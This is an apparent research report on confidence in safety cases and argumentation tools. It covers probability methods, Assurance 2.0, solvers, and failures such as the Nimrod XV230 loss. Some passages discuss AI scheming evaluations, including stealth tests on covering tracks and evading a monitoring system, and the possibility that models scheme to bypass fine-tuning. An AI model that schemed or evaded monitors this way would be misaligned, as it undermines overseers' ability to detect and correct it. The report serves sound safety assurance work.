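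*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, NASA report 2016, journal article 2017) examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. Most proposers offered a single example with a plausible answer as evidence that their method worked.

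Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each example, and succeeded for ten of the twelve. They then looked for a case where the method gave an implausible answer, keeping as close as they could to the proposers' own arguments, weights and data so that nobody could blame the result on misuse. They found counter-examples to nine methods but none to the other three, including two whose examples they hadn't been able to reproduce.

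They advise readers to try extreme cases on any new method. One of the twelve methods, by Denney, Pai and Habli, shows why. It calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in the proof. If the weights are equal, the proof is perfect and the specification is certainly wrong, the average is 0.5, even though a perfect proof of the wrong specification is worthless. With nine perfect premises and one that is certainly false, an equally weighted average would be 0.9. Dung's theory avoids this problem because one successful attack on a necessary premise defeats the whole argument.

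Bloomfield and Rushby took the criticism seriously and even overstated it, writing in their earlier report that all twelve methods could give implausible results. They suspected that the methods combined two tasks, measuring confidence in an argument and testing whether it was sound. In their 2025 report, they say that the new method avoids the counter-examples because assessors first check the logic separately.

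The diagnosis is convincing for the averaging example, but avoiding known counter-examples is a low standard. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for fielding a critical system. They also concluded that showing a method is better on average would take controlled experiments or historical studies. A worked example with a sensible answer isn't enough to show that.

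### Where the numbers come from

Every method above needs someone to supply probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried to make this step reproducible with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. The experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. They answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers varied least between rounds.

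On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus. It then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters to a cyber safety case was right. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the objection that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and so bypass fine-tuning. Repeating the procedure ten times changed the estimates by only a few percentage points.

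If the eight objections were independent, the chance that all of them are wrong would be about 1 in 3,700. Without that assumption, it could be as high as 27%, so the separate estimates do little to determine the combined probability. Neither figure describes a finished system, because the researchers who ran the panel expect further work on the safety case to reduce or remove most of these objections.

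The method is reproducible, but 50 copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people who learned about the subject in different ways. A newer model might estimate better, but this would be hard to check because an objection such as "aggregated scores miss real capabilities" may never be settled the way a forecasting question eventually is.

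*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* grades evidence in words rather than numbers, on a five-step scale: strong, moderate or weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. As with Good's measure, the reviewers asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false.

| Ability | Claim about the tests | Claim about deployment |
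|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Moderate: the model doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Weak: it lacks the stealth that matters in deployment |
| Situational awareness | Moderate: it doesn't reliably show the specific behaviours tested | Weak: it lacks the basic awareness that matters in deployment |

The grades drop because the same failures would be fairly likely even if the model had the dangerous ability. The reviewers gave most weight to two stealth tests, one about covering tracks and one about evading a monitoring system. Failing a third test, about breaking rules strategically, might reflect poor planning rather than poor stealth. A model might also fail the awareness tests but become aware of its situation in use, through memory or information that other software adds to its prompt.

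They gave three reasons for not reporting point estimates in their main text: the probabilities would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to deployment. The third reason seems decisive, because a ratio of 8.3 for the stealth tests would have led readers to think that the remaining uncertainty was about arithmetic.

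But words have drawbacks too. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby note that people interpreted "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. They also give an example of the danger of numbers, which is that managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the Challenger disaster despite engineers' serious concerns about the seals. Ranges would be a reasonable compromise. If the reviewers had written that a ratio for the deployment claims probably lay between 1 and 3, readers would have known what "weak" meant. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they didn't find the outputs directly useful.

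### Settling the objections first

Assurance 2.0 combines these pieces in two stages. Assessors first decide whether the argument is sound, which means that its steps hold, its evidence is weighty enough, and every objection has been refuted or accepted as a negligible risk. They attach probabilities only after that. According to *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the method, assessors use the probabilities to find weak parts of an argument, compare arguments for systems that need different levels of assurance, and examine residual risks, but not to make the overall decision.

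It is right to look for fatal objections before assigning probabilities, because a fatal objection then stops the case at the first stage and nobody can average it away. Nor does anyone at that stage have to invent a probability that a specification is wrong when they could read the specification. Dung's labels could handle part of the first stage by identifying which claims remain accepted.

A case can pass the first stage and still be unlikely. Ten premises at 0.95 may each have good evidence and no open objections, yet the second stage gives their conjunction a probability of 0.60. If that number has no influence on the decision, the company deploys anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report says that a numerical result can send assessors back to the logic. It would be safer to set the threshold for this in advance, since a developer under pressure to release will otherwise find reasons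 to ignore a low result.

The second-stage number also holds only if the first stage made no mistakes. If that number is 0.95 and there is a 10% chance that assessors missed a fatal objection, the guaranteed confidence is only about 0.86. Ten percent doesn't seem pessimistic for AI, given that half of the 20 defeaters in the DeepMind review were ones the company hadn't listed.

A bigger practical problem is that AI safety cases may never reach the second stage. The DeepMind reviewers didn't try to assess confidence in the top claim, because the case still had unresolved defeaters. But a company whose model is already in use can't wait for every dispute to end, and rough probabilities are most useful while objections are still open.

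*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests one such use, deciding what to investigate first. It ranks open defeaters by how likely they are to be right, how much they would affect the argument's soundness and the confidence in its top claim, and how much work they would take to resolve. The constellations example can supply part of that ranking. If B and C are independent, finding out whether the objection B is sound would move A's chance of surviving from 0.94 to either 0.80 or 1. Finding out whether the reply C is sound would move it to either 0.70 or 1. The possible drop is larger for C, which is a reason to check the fine-tuning first. The order would be the same if the assessor's probability for B were 0.25 or 0.4 instead of 0.3, but it would reverse if that probability were below 0.2, or if C's were below 0.7 instead of 0.8.

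## Software for safety cases and for argumentation

Computing labels for a real safety case currently takes two kinds of program that weren't designed to work together. Safety-case editors store claims, evidence and objections as text in a diagram, but compute little from them. Argumentation solvers compute which arguments are acceptable, but their input is usually a list of numbers without any text.

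### How safety-case tools handle an objection

Tools for assessing safety cases typically check structure, such as whether every claim leads to evidence, and give limited help with content, according to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025). The Assurance and Safety Case Environment (ASCE), a commercial editor for both CAE and GSN, fits this description. In version 5.1, according to Adelard's 2022 datasheet, *ASCE*, users can add defeaters to a CAE diagram as separate nodes, hide the ones they have addressed, and export the list as a table. In GSN diagrams, they can draw challenges and mark elements as defeated. Adelard's current product page also lists automatic structure checks and traffic-light confidence indicators, but no feature that works out which claims are defeated when an objection succeeds.

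Clarissa/ASCE evaluates Assurance 2.0 cases. The user supplies the diagram and writes a justification for each step. One plug-in then works out which claims are true or unsupported, another calculates confidence, and both can show their results on the diagram. Each step counts as sound until somebody attaches a defeater, so a case that nobody has reviewed can pass, as it can under grounded semantics.

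In 2024 the tool still didn't support what Bloomfield and colleagues call refutational reasoning, which means reasoning with false claims. It therefore couldn't automatically clear a refuted defeater, or complete an eliminative argument by inferring that the system is safe when the claim "the system is unsafe" is refuted.

That gap may still be open. The *Assurance 2.0* project page, which Bloomfield and Rushby have updated since the April 2026 review of DeepMind's safety case, lists tools for logical assessment, defeaters and residual doubts, but doesn't mention refutational reasoning.

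Astah GSN computes whether claims are in or out, using Takai and Kido's notation. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this as a more complex form of defeasible reasoning than GSN's own dialectic extension.

*OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates version 3 of the GSN standard into an ontology, a machine-readable set of categories and relationships, with 58 inference rules. The software is free and open-source. Users can load a safety case and query it, for example to find goals without evidence. A converter reads and writes ASCE files. The ontology has a category for defeaters and separate flags for "in doubt" and "defeated". Its rules pass some failures along the links between elements. For example, if an assumption is invalid, everything that depends on it as context is also invalid.

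OntoGSN's rule language is monotonic, meaning new facts never remove an earlier conclusion. A successful reply to an objection can't clear a flag the objection caused, so someone has to change the data and rerun the rules. The sample query for goals "affected by" a jailbreak objection returns only the elements the objection directly challenges, not the claims above them.

SmartGSN (Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues, 2024) is a web editor that uses language models to draft safety cases. Users give GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo a template and facts about a system, then correct the draft. The tool can also turn structured prose into a diagram and check whether a case follows a known template. Its listed features don't include defeaters.

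The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, defined the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) as a common format for moving cases between editors. SACM can record that a claim is defeated or that a relationship counts against its target. But the conversion rules in SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* don't cover challenges. For example, CG1 is the counter-claim that the testers missed some of the model's ability. A converter that followed only these rules would turn CG1 into an ordinary claim and drop the arrow showing what it challenges.

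The same rules turn every GSN justification into a claim marked "axiomatic". Justification J1, that a capable model would have solved at least one task, is probably the most doubtful statement in the argument, but nobody could attack it if another program treated such claims as ASPIC+ axioms.

| Tool or format | Can it store an objection? | What does it compute from the objection? |
|---|---|---|
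| ASCE | Yes | Nothing that Adelard describes; users mark what is defeated |
| Clarissa/ASCE | Yes | Which claims become unsupported; not refutation, as of 2024 |
| Astah GSN | Yes | In or out, following Takai and Kido |
| OntoGSN | Yes | Some failures along links, without withdrawing them later |
| SmartGSN | Not a listed feature | Nothing |
| SACM | Yes, but the GSN conversion rules omit challenges | Nothing, since it is a format |

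### What argumentation solvers compute

The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) has compared solvers since 2015, as Lagniez, Lonca and colleagues (2021), in *Design and Results of ICCMA 2021*, recount. In its format, the hacking dispute takes four lines, with A to D numbered 1 to 4:

```
p af 4
2 1
3 2
4 3
```

The first line gives the number of arguments, and each later line gives one attack. If a user asks whether argument 1 is in every preferred extension, the solver prints "NO" and then "w 2 4", which stands for the extension {B, D}, as a counterexample.

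The sixth competition ran in 2025, and Wallner (2026), in *ICCMA 2025*, announced the final results that February. The organisers used 322 frameworks, none with fewer than 100 arguments, and gave each solver 20 minutes of processor time per problem. A solver's score was its average time in seconds, with each failure counted as 2,400. The scores in ICCMA's *Results and Data* therefore limit how many problems the winners can have failed to solve:

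| Question | Best solver | Score | Problems solved, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is X in at least one preferred extension? | mu-toksia | 88 | 311 of 322 |
| Is X in every preferred extension? | mu-toksia | 127 | 305 of 322 |
| Find one preferred extension | Fudge | 98 | 309 of 322 |

Solvers can therefore handle a safety case with a few hundred arguments even under preferred semantics, unless its cycles are unusually complex. ICCMA dropped grounded semantics, the default best suited to safety cases, from its competition in 2021, but grounded semantics takes so little computation that it doesn't need a competitive solver.

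*Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner) describes other tracks that resemble safety reviews more closely. In the dynamics track, solvers answer a series of questions about a framework that keeps changing, as a safety case does when new objections arrive. Another track uses assumption-based argumentation, in which arguments follow from assumptions by rules, and an argument attacks an assumption by deriving its contrary. ASPforABA won all six contests in that track. One set of problems was deliberately hard, but those modelled on a real application turned out to be computationally simple. This is weak but encouraging evidence that real safety cases would also be easy to compute.

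For a release decision, a solver's reliability matters more than its speed. Solvers in the main track had to supply a set of arguments to prove that an argument was in some extension or missing from one. The format has no such proof that an argument is in every extension, which is the result a developer wants under the sceptical standard. It seems worthwhile for an assessor to run a second solver, since the two entrants in the dynamics track disagreed about one problem of this kind.

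Other software works with the contents of arguments. ASPforASPIC evaluates theories written in ASPIC+. Rules with variables must first be grounded, which means replacing each rule with a copy for each relevant combination of values. A rule about a single test task becomes 60 rules for the hacking tests, and a rule comparing two tasks can become 3,600. *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* (2025) addresses this step, and a tool called ANGRY is available for it. Programmers can also use TweetyProject, a collection of Java libraries that covers Dung's frameworks, bipolar frameworks and ASPIC+, or PyArg, a Python library for abstract and structured argumentation.

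### Carneades and its proof standards

Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Douglas Walton designed Carneades with legal argument in mind. It lets users set a different standard of proof for each statement. Users enter statements, arguments for and against them, and a weight for each argument. The software works out which arguments apply (those whose premises hold) and then whether each statement meets its standard.

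Suppose the log of 60 failures supports, with weight 0.7, the claim that the model can't carry out a complete attack, and another laboratory's report of a successful attack opposes the claim with weight 0.4. The user also has to choose thresholds for two of the standards. In this example, "clear and convincing" requires a supporting weight above 0.6 and a lead of more than 0.2 over the opposing weight, and "beyond reasonable doubt" also requires the opposing weight to be below 0.3.

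| Standard | What it requires | Is the claim accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one applicable argument in favour | Yes |
| Preponderance of evidence | The strongest argument in favour outweighs the strongest against | Yes |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The strongest argument in favour is strong enough and far enough ahead | Yes |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The same, and the strongest argument against is weak | No |
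| Dialectical validity | At least one applicable argument in favour and none against | No |

A regulator could therefore require proof beyond reasonable doubt for the top claim but only a scintilla of evidence to sustain an objection. But somebody has to justify the weights and thresholds, and raising the 0.3 threshold to 0.5 would reverse the fourth verdict.

### Turning a safety case into a logic program

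*Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (Rushby, 2013) is an early proposal for combining safety-case software with argumentation software. Rushby thought pairing a theorem prover with an argumentation system could be viable, but preferred to add switches to the theorem prover. Each premise becomes "if there is no defeater for this premise, it is true". A reviewer can switch on a defeater to see which conclusions no longer follow, or work backwards from a false conclusion to the defeaters that could explain it. Writing a small published example in this form also showed that the example's paragraph about software integrity levels wasn't properly connected to the rest of the argument.

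The closest existing bridge is an export from ASCE to s(CASP), a logic programming system. Users start with a query, and s(CASP) searches for rules and facts that establish it. In the notation, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". Without objections, the argument from the 60 tasks is:

```
failed_60_tasks.
tasks_representative.
cannot_attack :- failed_60_tasks, tasks_representative.
```

The first two lines are facts, and the third is the inference step. Now a reviewer objects that the testers missed some hidden ability. Bloomfield and colleagues would add this defeater to the rule with a minus sign, so that the claim holds only if the defeater is refuted:

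```
cannot_attack :- failed_60_tasks, tasks_representative,
                 -hidden_ability.
```

Rajasekharan, Zeng and Gupta, in *Argument analysis using Answer Set Programming and Semantics-guided Large Language Models*, use "not" instead, so that a claim holds unless the defeater is proved:

```
cannot_attack :- failed_60_tasks, tasks_representative,
                 not hidden_ability.
```

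They borrow their terminology from Assurance 2.0, and Gupta also worked on Clarissa, yet the two forms often disagree. Suppose the reviewer supports the objection by pointing out that the testers used basic prompts, and the developer replies that a fine-tuned version also failed. Each form treats the reply to the objection in the same way as it treats the objection to the claim:

| State of the dispute | Only if the defeater is refuted | Unless the defeater is proved |
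|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has a doubt but no evidence | Claim not proved | Claim proved |
| The reviewer gives evidence and nobody replies | Claim not proved | Claim not proved |
| The developer defeats the reviewer's argument | Claim not proved | Claim proved |
| Somebody proves that there is no hidden ability | Claim proved | Claim proved |

Neither form handles both bare doubts and successful replies well. A combined rule would:

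```
cannot_attack :- failed_60_tasks, tasks_representative,
                 investigated(hidden_ability),
                 not hidden_ability.
```

A bare doubt would then block the claim until somebody had investigated it, and a successful reply would restore the claim. A regulator could still insist on the strict form for the most dangerous possibilities. The template in *Defeater Cards* has fields for an objection's status and severity, which a program could use to choose between the two rules. The weak point is that a developer could mark a doubt as investigated after a very short investigation.

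### How Dung's semantics match logic programming

Dung showed in 1995 that two rules are enough to turn any attack graph into a logic program:

```
accepted(X) :- argument(X), not defeated(X).
defeated(X) :- attacks(Y, X), accepted(Y).
```

The program's facts list the arguments and attacks. A set of statements is a stable model of a program if the rules derive exactly that set when everything outside it counts as false. The stable models of this program correspond to Dung's stable extensions. The program also has a single, more cautious well-founded model, in which each statement is true, false or undefined. This model corresponds to the grounded labelling, where these values mean in, out and undecided, respectively.

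For example, the conflict between C and D gives two stable models, one in which C is accepted and one in which D is accepted, and a well-founded model that leaves all four arguments undefined.

ASPARTIX, from the Vienna University of Technology, applies this idea to many semantics. The user writes the graph as a list of facts and chooses a file of rules for the semantics, and a general-purpose solver returns the extensions.

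The choice of logic programming system therefore affects how cautiously a safety tool accepts claims. s(CASP) uses stable models, and a query succeeds if it holds in at least one of them, which is credulous acceptance. With the lenient rules and a standoff between C and D, the queries for the safety claim and for its negation would both succeed. A cautious assessor should run both and accept the claim only if the positive query succeeds and the negative one fails. Requiring the positive query to succeed also prevents a claim from passing because no stable model exists. In a case without cycles, the two semantics agree, so these precautions are unnecessary.

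### What the 2024 study checked

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the export in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, using a safety and security case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot, flying autonomous surveillance missions. Users first break each claim into an object, a property and an environment. For example, "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" becomes the object "ArduCopter software", the property "fit for purpose" and the environment "intended environment". This is tedious, so a language model can fill in the fields, although the paper describes this support as limited so far.

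ASCE then exports the case as rules and facts, along with the top claim and its negation as separate queries. The researchers checked six properties:

- **Justification:** the top claim follows from the evidence, and no defeater is unresolved.
- **Correct use of templates:** every reusable sub-argument has the properties and evidence that its template requires.
- **Consistency:** no object has conflicting properties, such as "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks".
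- **Adequacy:** a claim has every kind of support that its rule demands. ArduCopter's top claim needed the software to meet its intent, be correct and be innocuous.
- **Completeness:** all objects of one type share a required property. In the example, the security assessment lacked the property "process complete".
- **Compatible templates:** the case doesn't combine templates that conflict, such as two written for different levels of software assurance.

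When a query fails, the user runs its negation to get an explanation. In the adequacy example, this identified the missing statement that the software is innocuous. The explanation appears as a tree on a web page, and the exported rules keep the identifiers of the original nodes, so a reviewer can trace the fault back to the diagram.

Only the check on justification resembles Dung's question of which arguments can be accepted. The other five examine content that an attack graph leaves out, and they may well be more useful to a reviewer, but people have to write the rules for them first. For example, s(CASP) can report that nobody has called the software innocuous only because the researchers had specified that somebody should. The researchers were still exploring how to identify defeaters automatically from missing information.

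The study is good evidence that the translation works on a realistic example, but not that it improves reviews. Some of the failures it shows were included to illustrate the output. Murugesan and colleagues also mention positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases in avionics and nuclear power, but that feedback doesn't measure how many real faults the checks found or how much time they saved.

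### From a GSN file to a solver and back

A pipeline from GSN to Dung-style labels would need seven steps. Existing tools cover parts of most of them.

| Step | What exists | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Export the diagram with its challenges and a permanent identifier for each node | ASCE files and OntoGSN's converter | SACM conversion rules that include challenges |
| 2. Write claims so that a program can detect conflicts | ASCE's fields for object, property and environment | A shared vocabulary, and people to check which claims conflict |
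| 3. Record which subclaims are alternatives, which steps have exceptions and which premises need backing | Separate "and" and "or" steps in Clarissa/ASCE | A standard way to record all this in a GSN file |
| 4. Build the arguments and attacks | Software for ASPIC+ and assumption-based argumentation | A converter from GSN or SACM into its input format |
| 5. Compute the labels | ICCMA solvers, ASPARTIX and libraries | Nothing essential |
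| 6. Return the labels to the diagram with reasons | s(CASP)'s explanations, which keep node identifiers | A display for in, out and undecided, and explanations for other solvers |
| 7. Recompute after each change | Solvers that handle changing graphs | A connection between the editor's change history and the solver |

Steps 4 and 6 look like ordinary programming, and a small team could probably build a first version on OntoGSN, whose code is public. Steps 2 and 3 are harder because they depend on what the developer meant, which a GSN file often doesn't record. A language model could propose answers, but the developer and the reviewer would have to approve them, since a wrong "or" could leave a claim accepted after it loses evidence it needs.

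Step 7 also involves more than running the solver again. If a developer changes "cannot carry out a complete attack" to "is unlikely to carry out a complete attack", the node keeps its identifier and all its attacks, but another laboratory's single successful attempt may no longer contradict the claim. The editor should therefore flag every attack on or by a reworded claim until somebody has checked that it still applies.

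## Known failures of safety cases and which ones a formal check could catch

Connecting a safety-case editor to an argumentation solver is worthwhile only if it catches important mistakes. The best-known failure of a safety case preceded an accident that killed 14 people.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes the crew's last minutes. Within 90 seconds of finishing a mid-air refuelling, they received two warnings at almost the same time. They sent a Mayday and turned towards Kandahar, but they couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing everyone on board.

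Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The design flaws that made this possible dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, so the danger was decades old when the safety case was due.

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the executive summary of the review, the manufacturer BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The finished case claimed that the Nimrod was safe, which most of those involved had assumed from the start because the aircraft had flown successfully for 30 years.

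The safety case listed the hot-air duct as Hazard H73. But BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports. The ministry's team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

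Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would also have identified the fire risk from the refuelling system, which the Nimrod case missed. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the case didn't address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

The review blamed careless work and the conditions that encouraged it. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and safety lost priority. A 1998 report had warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened safe standards. In November 2004 the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thinks should have been a "wake up call". Crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. According to Army Technology,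 the head of the ministry's team later told the inquest that the hazard assessment contained mistakes and could have identified the fault.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the accident. He recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", making them shorter, and giving the people who fly and maintain the equipment a major role in writing them.

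### What researchers have found in other safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) tested whether faulty reasoning is common in safety cases. The researchers found eight public safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. One supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe. Another argued that a Swiss clay formation could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years. The third was a preliminary study for a safety case covering all European airspace. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked the reasoning they thought faulty, then agreed on a combined list.

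| Type of problem | Aircraft separation | Waste store | Whole airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant reasons or wrong conclusions | 20 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| Missing or insufficient evidence | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| All problems | 29 | 2 | 14 | 45 |

The large number in the first cell mostly reflects one weak inference that the aircraft separation argument used about 15 times. The counts also depend heavily on the reviewer. Only 8 of the 45 problems were marked by both reviewers, partly because one of them stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times. But each also found two ambiguous passages in the aircraft separation case, and none of these were the same.

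Greenwell and colleagues then combined five general lists of fallacies and removed those they thought unlikely to appear in a safety case. This left 33 fallacies in eight categories: circular reasoning, diversionary arguments, fallacious appeals, mathematical fallacies, unsupported assertions, anecdotal arguments, omission of key evidence, and linguistic fallacies.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* extends the list beyond faulty reasoning. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues searched 20 years of literature but gathered only six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones, because few safety cases are public and many papers that include one don't mention any defeaters. They sorted the defeaters they found into seven categories.

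| Category | Example from a drone safety case |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air |
| Contextual | The pilot miscalculates the length of the mission |
| Evidence validity | The tests of maximum wind speed didn't include turbulence |
| Requirements | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system |
| Structural | The transmitter has no backup |
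| Adversarial | Somebody jams the signal |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon confuses the obstacle detector |

The researchers acknowledge that the categories overlap, and they don't report how often each kind of defeater occurred. The taxonomy is therefore more useful as a checklist than as evidence about what usually goes wrong.

The same group published *Defeater Cards* in June 2026, after finding that engineers often record defeaters too briefly for anyone else to assess them. Some published defeaters were little more than "Unless it doesn't work." From 46 papers, the group derived 16 criteria for a useful record, such as giving the reason for dismissing a defeater and stating what should make someone reconsider it.

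Their card has sections for what, why, who, when, where and how. One example is a drone that combines radar, optical and radio data to detect other aircraft. Its safety case assumed that combining several sensors made detection more reliable, but according to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can make the errors worse. The group has published a dozen further cards, but hasn't yet tested whether they help reviewers.

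Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, identifies three weaknesses in how people produce safety cases:

- **Confirmation bias:** they look for evidence that the system is safe and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't.
- **After-the-fact assurance:** they start when the design is finished, so the safety case can't influence it.
- **Paperwork for its own sake:** they aim to produce a document instead of finding out whether the system is safe.

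The Nimrod team showed all three. The second is partly excusable, because the aircraft was designed in the 1960s and the safety case dates from 2002. But the team could still have changed the aircraft or restricted its use.

### What a graph reveals and what somebody has to add

A program could detect the first four failures in the table from the structure of a well-drawn argument, but it would need other information to detect the last four.

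| Failure | Example | What detection requires |
|---|---|---|
| Circular support | A log is reliable because the model can't alter it, and the model can't alter it because the log shows no changes | Support links, and a rule that support must start from evidence |
| Contradictory premises | One requirement allows a drone to fly in more radio interference than another says it can handle | Both limits as premises, and a rule that they conflict |
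| Undeveloped claim | "Hazard H73 is under control", with nothing beneath it | A rule that claims without support are not accepted |
| Unanswered objection | A drone's sensors disagree and it misses other aircraft | An attack link with no successful reply |
| Missing hazard | The hazard log for an insulin pump omits allergic reactions | Somebody who knows about the allergy |
| Irrelevant evidence | A flight-training specification exists, so the training design is valid | Somebody who notices that a specification can be bad |
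| Wrong system boundary | Each region's airspace is safe, so all European airspace is safe | Somebody who asks what happens when aircraft cross between regions |
| Outdated assumption | The safety case for an old aircraft describes it as designed, without wear | Somebody who compares the description with the aircraft |

Dung's attack graph by itself catches only the unanswered objection. It would accept the claim about H73 because nobody has attacked it. Catching the other three structural failures requires additions such as support links, premises that need backing, or strict rules.

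A formal check can catch some circular support. Suppose the only rules are that if the log is unaltered, the model can't alter it, and that if the model can't alter the log, the log is unaltered. In ASPIC+, every argument has to start from a premise. If neither statement is a premise, there is no argument for either, so the system accepts neither. But if the developer enters one of them as a premise in slightly different words, the circle disappears from the graph, so the check still depends on careful translation of the safety case into formal terms.

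Even a perfect translation of what the developer wrote isn't enough for a formal check to catch irrelevant evidence. In the aircraft separation case, the claim about flight training had four supporting statements, and Greenwell and colleagues judged only one relevant. The other three said that people had specified various parts of the training. If the developer replaced those three with strong evidence that the training worked, the graph would have the same shape and labels.

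However, once somebody writes down the objection that a specification doesn't show validity, the graph can represent it as an undercutting attack. The same is true of the other failures in the lower half of the table. Somebody has to think of an objection before the semantics can be used to work out its consequences.

### Do the worst failures escape?

The worst failures may be the ones a graph can't show, and the published counts seem to support this. Almost all of the 45 problems that Greenwell and colleagues found concern relevance, missing evidence or wording. A structural check could have caught at least one problem they describe, in which the waste-store argument claimed to treat uncertainties conservatively but gave no evidence for this. Of their 33 types of fallacy, only a circular argument reliably has a distinctive shape in a graph. Ignored counter-evidence becomes visible once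 somebody enters it. By the same standard, a graph would reveal only two or three of the 38 subtypes in the defeater taxonomy.

However, these lists were likely to favour that result. Greenwell and colleagues left out formal fallacies, partly because software can check purely deductive arguments. They also left out fallacies in refuting an opponent, because refutations rarely appear in safety cases. Both are the kinds of mistake a formal system handles best. Counting types also doesn't show how often each one occurs, and neither taxonomy rates how much harm a failure caused. The counts are good evidence that a structural check would miss most of what careful readers find, but not that it would miss the most harmful failures.

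Nimrod is a partial counterexample, because the hazard that destroyed the aircraft was on the list with no completed assessment:

| Weakness in the safety case | Would a structural check have found it? |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems left H73 "Open" and "Unclassified" | Yes. The claim that H73 was under control had no support |
| The ministry's team rated H73 "Tolerable" | No, unless somebody disputed the rating |
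| The case missed the fire risk from refuelling | No, unless somebody raised it |

A computed label could have helped at the handover. The people who signed off the work hadn't read the reports, and the manufacturer hid how much was unfinished. It would have been much harder to misrepresent a diagram showing that the top claim was unsupported and that 40% of the hazards beneath it were still open.

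The check probably wouldn't have saved the aircraft, though, because it would have passed once the ministry's team rated H73 "Tolerable". The same would have happened in Assurance 2.0 if the team had accepted H73 as a residual risk with a poor justification. A formal check would have forced someone to make a decision about H73, but the team did make one, and it was wrong.

The external review of DeepMind's scheming case also found both kinds of failure. A program could detect the circular reasoning from the argument's structure, but not the failure to define "severe harm". Formal checks therefore seem able to catch more than trivial mistakes. But the most dangerous mistakes often involve a judgement about the world, and a program can show that a judgement is missing much more easily than that it is wrong.

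Haddon-Cave complains that audits of safety cases tend to examine the process instead of the substance, and that GSN diagrams can be so complex that they give false comfort. He cites a warning by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, that people are "dazzled" by coloured diagrams. A diagram with computed green labels could have the same effect, especially on a manager who doesn't know that green means only that no recorded objection succeeded.

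### Requiring a search for objections

One response is to require developers to look for the missing objections, and Hawkins makes this part of writing a safety case. After adding each level of the argument, the developers have to look for significant challenges to it, decide how to address them, and make any necessary changes before continuing. Independent reviewers then look for challenges the developers missed.

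Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump. The developers argue that the pump is adequately safe because they have addressed every hazard in its hazard log, which lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. They then find a report that similar pumps have caused allergic reactions. If the first three hazards are well controlled, the argument goes through these stages:

| Stage | Status of the safety claim |
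|---|---|
| Before anyone finds the report | Accepted |
| The report challenges the hazard log | Not accepted |
| The developers add the allergy to the log | The challenge is defeated |
| They add a claim that the allergy risk is under control | Not accepted until that claim has support |

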